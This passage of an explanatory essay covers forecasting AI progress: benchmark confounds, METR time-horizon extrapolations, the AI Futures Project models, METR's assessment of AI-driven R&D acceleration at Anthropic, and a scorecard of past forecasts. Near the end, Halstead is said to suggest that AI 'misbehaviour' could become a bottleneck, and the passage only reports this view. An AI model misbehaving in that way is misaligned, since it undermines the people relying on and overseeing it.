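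MindStudio, an AI software company, says OpenAI's launch chart for GPT-6 Astra raises this problem. Using an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the 2025 puzzles. OpenAI compared this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. Using the adapter may be fair if OpenAI's products normally work that way, but readers can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the model.

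Poor results may also come from a flaw in the test. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shojaee and colleagues, in which the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed once puzzles reached a certain complexity, and a reply by Lawsen that disputes the study's method. Accuracy can collapse in this way when a test requires a longer answer than the model can write. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, takes at least 32,767 moves with 15 discs. At five tokens per move, a full list needs more than 160,000 tokens, so a model limited to 64,000 will fail even if it can work out how to solve the puzzle. An evaluator could check whether it can by asking for a short program that prints the moves.

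When scores can't answer the question, researchers can read the record of what the agent did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that a pass rate shows what a model achieved but not how. If the transcript of a failed market study shows that the search tool returned an error and the agent never received the sales data, the scaffold needs repair. If the data were in the agent's context window and it made up a figure anyway, the model is more likely at fault.

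## How are the maps used to forecast progress, and how well has that worked?

Forecasters who use a map of limitations have to estimate how fast the gaps are closing, because the map doesn't show when they will close. They can watch for signs named in advance, extend the trend in a single measure, or extend a trend and then add time for abilities the trend doesn't cover.

### Watching for signs

Heitmann and colleagues designed AISI's indicators for forecasting progress. To use an indicator to estimate the probability that AGI is close, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely the indicator would be to appear if AGI were close, and how likely if it weren't.

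Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AI will be able to automate most cognitive labour by 2030. They think AI has an 80% chance of getting a paper into a top journal by the end of 2026 if it is on course to reach that level by 2030, and a 40% chance if it isn't. If the paper appears, their 30% should rise to 46% (0.24 out of 0.52). If it doesn't, their 30% should fall to about 13%.

This only works if people can agree on whether the sign appeared. In January 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated about a 20% chance that, within the year, AI would write from scratch a paper good enough for a top venue in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Cotra reviews that forecast and nine others in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra announced that AI had passed the test. Several people objected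 that agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves, and Cotra now calls the outcome ambiguous. In the example above, a dispute like this would leave it unclear whether the estimate should be 46% or 13%.

Signs of progress can also share a cause. If one improvement makes agents both better at long tasks and more reliable, seeing both changes is little more evidence than seeing one.

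### Extending a trend

A forecaster who extends a trend needs a current value, a target and a rate of growth. METR's time horizon is the usual choice because it has grown roughly exponentially, so the time remaining is

doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours. Anthropic began using it internally in February 2026 and announced it in April, so March is a fair starting date. Reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, would require a 10.4-fold increase, which is about 3.4 doublings. The table shows when the horizon would reach that length at four different doubling times. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, and the others come from METR.

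| Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's original estimate) | 24 months | March 2028 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 15 months | June 2027 |
| 3.5 months (models of 2024 and 2025) | 12 months | March 2027 |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 10 months | January 2027 |

All four dates are well before 2030, when AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks in two of GO-Science's scenarios. But a month of software work is a much narrower target than most cognitive labour, and the calculation depends on several assumptions.

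Uncertainty about the starting value is the smallest problem. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, but if the true figure was 32, the forecast date would be only one doubling earlier. The success rate matters more. The 16-hour figure is for a 50% chance of success, and at 80% the model's horizon was about 4 hours. Going from 4 to 167 hours takes 5.4 doublings, which would last until spring 2029 at seven months each, or October 2027 at 3.5. OpenAI's usage data implied a horizon of about two hours for October 2026, at 50% success. Starting from that figure with the same doubling times gives mid-2030 or August 2028.

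The sum also assumes that a month-long task differs from an hour-long one only in length. In an earlier post, Planned Obsolescence (2026) questions this. Teams often split month-long projects among several people, which can't usefully be done with debugging a single failing test, and a project that takes years may be little more than a bundle of shorter ones. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and the horizon would stop being informative. Cotra doubts it will be that simple, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months.

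In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* disputed the popular conclusion that METR's trend put AGI within five years. It argued that the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend has since sped up, which weakens the case against those forecasts. The broader objection still holds, because further doublings would not show whether an agent can learn a job or work out what a client wants.

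### Adding time for the gaps

The timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tried to deal with this by putting the missing abilities into the sum. Its target was a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the coding work of an AI company. The forecasters first estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. They then listed what an AI with a top score might still be unable to do and estimated how long each gap would take to close:

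- tasks much longer than those in the benchmark
- large, complicated codebases
- work without outside feedback
- several interacting projects at once
- specialised skills that AI companies need
- working cheaply and fast enough to replace people

If, for example, the benchmark takes 12 months and the six gaps take 6, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 months, the total is 30 months. If AI makes research 50% faster while developers work on the gaps, those 18 months shrink to 12 and the total to 24. Adding the gaps is right only if each estimate covers the extra time needed after the earlier gaps have closed. If developers could close all six at the same time, the gaps would take only 6 months.

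I think the gap list is the closest to a map turned into a forecast. Its main advantage is that a critic can dispute one entry without rejecting the rest.

The times are mostly guesses, and a gap that nobody thought of adds no time to the forecast unless the forecaster includes an allowance for it.

The same group, the AI Futures Project, replaced this forecast in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from METR's trend but doesn't assume it will continue at a constant rate. Growth could slow as chips, energy or investment run short, or speed up as AI helps with AI research. The horizon may also grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

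The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until an "Automated Coder" can replace a company's whole coding staff. In the second, AI acquires the research taste of the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers, and progress either accelerates dramatically or stalls until more computing power arrives.

With typical settings, the old model forecast the superhuman coder for 2027 or 2028, and the new one forecast it for 2032. Most of the shift came from a better account of how much partly automated research speeds up progress, and little of it came from new evidence, so one modelling choice can move a forecast by years. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in about three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

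By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had largely lost confidence in the time horizon as a basis for forecasts, since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. It now prefers "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version of the model assumes that the part above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. On those estimates, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

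The starting value matters far more here than with time horizons. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for current uplift was 1.04, the low end of a METR study that METR thinks was biased downwards. Starting from that value, the forecast requires 8.9 doublings and gives a date of spring 2030.

The group also extrapolated revenue, and all three anchors gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found the agreement striking. The agreement would be more reassuring if different people had chosen the settings for each method, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, explains that combined revenue can grow at a faster rate even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic speeds up. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic becomes a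 larger part of the total.

Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version of the AI Futures model with only eight parameters, which makes it easier to see which assumption drives the result. According to METR, it predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. That date isn't directly comparable with Kokotajlo's, because a company could automate its coding years before it automated nearly all of its research.

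### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR tried to measure the feedback that these models assume. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training and computing power, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

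METR's estimate that the pace had roughly doubled (range 1.3 to 3 times) applies only to well-specified tasks. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI, with wide uncertainty. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, and the pace would be about 1.2 without it. AI helped mostly by assisting people. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

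Outsiders can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Zvi quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. McCandlish says Anthropic redacted the details because they are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

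The philosopher Toby Ord has made the strongest published objection, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and that the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for that jump. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left in. He may be right, but accepting his reply means giving weight to evidence that readers can't see.

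METR itself cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when compared with its rivals' models than with its own earlier ones, perhaps because it was catching up. But the index may miss some progress, since its mathematics scores hadn't risen much faster in a year when AI solved famous open problems.

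In quick polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them 12 times as productive, but METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) makes a more careful estimate from the amount of code, calculating that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, doubling output needn't double the pace of progress, because researchers may still have to wait for experiments.

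A forecaster could use METR's result to halve the doubling time in the earlier example, from seven months to 3.5 months. Halving it again would be riskier because recent trends may already include some of the acceleration.

### More computing power, or new ideas?

All of these methods assume that whatever has driven progress will keep doing so. People who expect scaling to remove the remaining limitations point to how often it has removed others. Kokotajlo describes the last ten years as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". METR found no clear shortage of computing power, data or algorithmic improvements that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. However, it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view changed several times during the investigation.

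The strongest argument that new ideas are needed is the cost of scaling. *METR Time Horizons* argues that developers can't keep buying chips at the current rate for long after 2030, because it would cost trillions of dollars. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, progress would depend on slower gains in efficiency. An ability that no amount of training can provide, such as learning on the job, could then take a long time to achieve.

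The acceleration of 2024 is awkward both for the view that progress is just a matter of buying chips and for the view that language models are a dead end. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. By the calculation in *METR Time Horizons*, horizons that double every 3.5 months would, after two years, be about ten times as long as horizons that double every seven months. Reasoning models used a new way of training that didn't need computing power to grow any faster, but developers found it in time and then scaled it up on the same kind of model.

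*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the benefit would run out in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing power. METR's results from Anthropic suggest the opposite so far. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* says that progress in mathematics and programming sped up in 2024, but that progress on tasks whose results are harder to verify may not have.

Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims about AI's limits, except those about continual learning and data efficiency. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wouldn't have been surprised if developers had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level in either, but also thought that both might be only a few years away. If another new idea is necessary, how soon it comes depends largely on whether AI can help find it. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude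 Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on verifiable tasks. This gives some support to the faster forecasts, though the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had the most trouble with taste on open-ended questions.

### How the forecasts have done

The most systematic recent scoring, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), covers 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own.

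| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
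| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

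Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% reflects about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small gain on a hard test can be an early sign of rapid improvement.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, when OpenAI produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Nobody had formally validated the solution when Todd wrote. The proof of the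 Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly from a belief that having new insights was very different from solving problems with known answers. AISI's map also treats original insight as a separate barrier, and in mathematics this assumption made Todd's forecast worse. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

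Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, when the actual result was 40.7%. The median was also close on several other benchmarks, and was clearly too low only on Cybench, a computer security test, where it was 62% and the result was 82%. Todd and most other forecasters were also right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by late 2026. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who said AI would improve very fast were right, but that those who said it would transform the world have yet to see the growth and job losses they expected.

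Cotra's forecast for time horizons went out of date faster than any other in Todd's table. On 14 January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance of staying below 40. Cotra had raised the median only slightly, from a little under 20 hours, to account for the faster recent trend. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In March, Cotra judged 24 hours much too low and guessed more than 100, but warned that METR might not be able to measure a horizon that long.

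Cotra's ten forecasts about specific tasks did better. Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of doing five of the tasks in 2026 and a 20% chance of doing each of the others, so about five should come true by December. By mid-August, AI had done roughly four, counting the mathematics paper. It had completed a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably make a passable visual novel. It was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, which Cotra blames on unreliability and poor judgment, and Cotra couldn't tell whether it could manage a child's birthday party. A reader could have predicted this pattern fairly well from AISI's headings on checkability and complex environments, but not the dates.

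Lists of things AI can't do have usually become outdated. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* listed mathematical problems that need new insight among the things AI couldn't do. Three months later, AI disproved the unit distance conjecture. But some early forecasts of AGI were too optimistic. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted it for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Progress has also been a little slower than *AI 2027* predicted. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and it admits that China has not merged its AI projects as the scenario described for mid-2026. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

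### Where forecasters disagree now

METR's report from Anthropic led several forecasters to expect superintelligence sooner. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He said the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely. Shlegeris now thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that a company will build superintelligence within a year.

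The AI Futures Project focuses first on coding and then on research taste. Once AI has both, the group expects it to help remove the other limitations. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was still around the middle of 2028. His colleague Brendan Halstead gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, and suggested that AI's poor reasoning habits or misbehaviour could become the bottleneck even if its technical skill keeps growing. These forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as the technology allows. A slowdown like the one Anthropic's chief executive called for in September would push the dates back.

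Patel has long treated AI's inability to learn on the job as its decisive limitation, but in November 2026 forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast on 27 November, gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. In earlier writing, Erdil argued that research requires both clever researchers and experiments, which need computing power. If so, adding millions of automated researchers would help less and less while the supply of chips stayed the same.

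Kokotajlo and Erdil could both be right about their dates, because an AI company might automate its coding in 2028 and the rest of the economy might take until 2040. They would still disagree about the years in between. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic should level off once AI has taken over most of the coding if experiments are the bottleneck, but it should continue if research taste can make up for a shortage of experiments.
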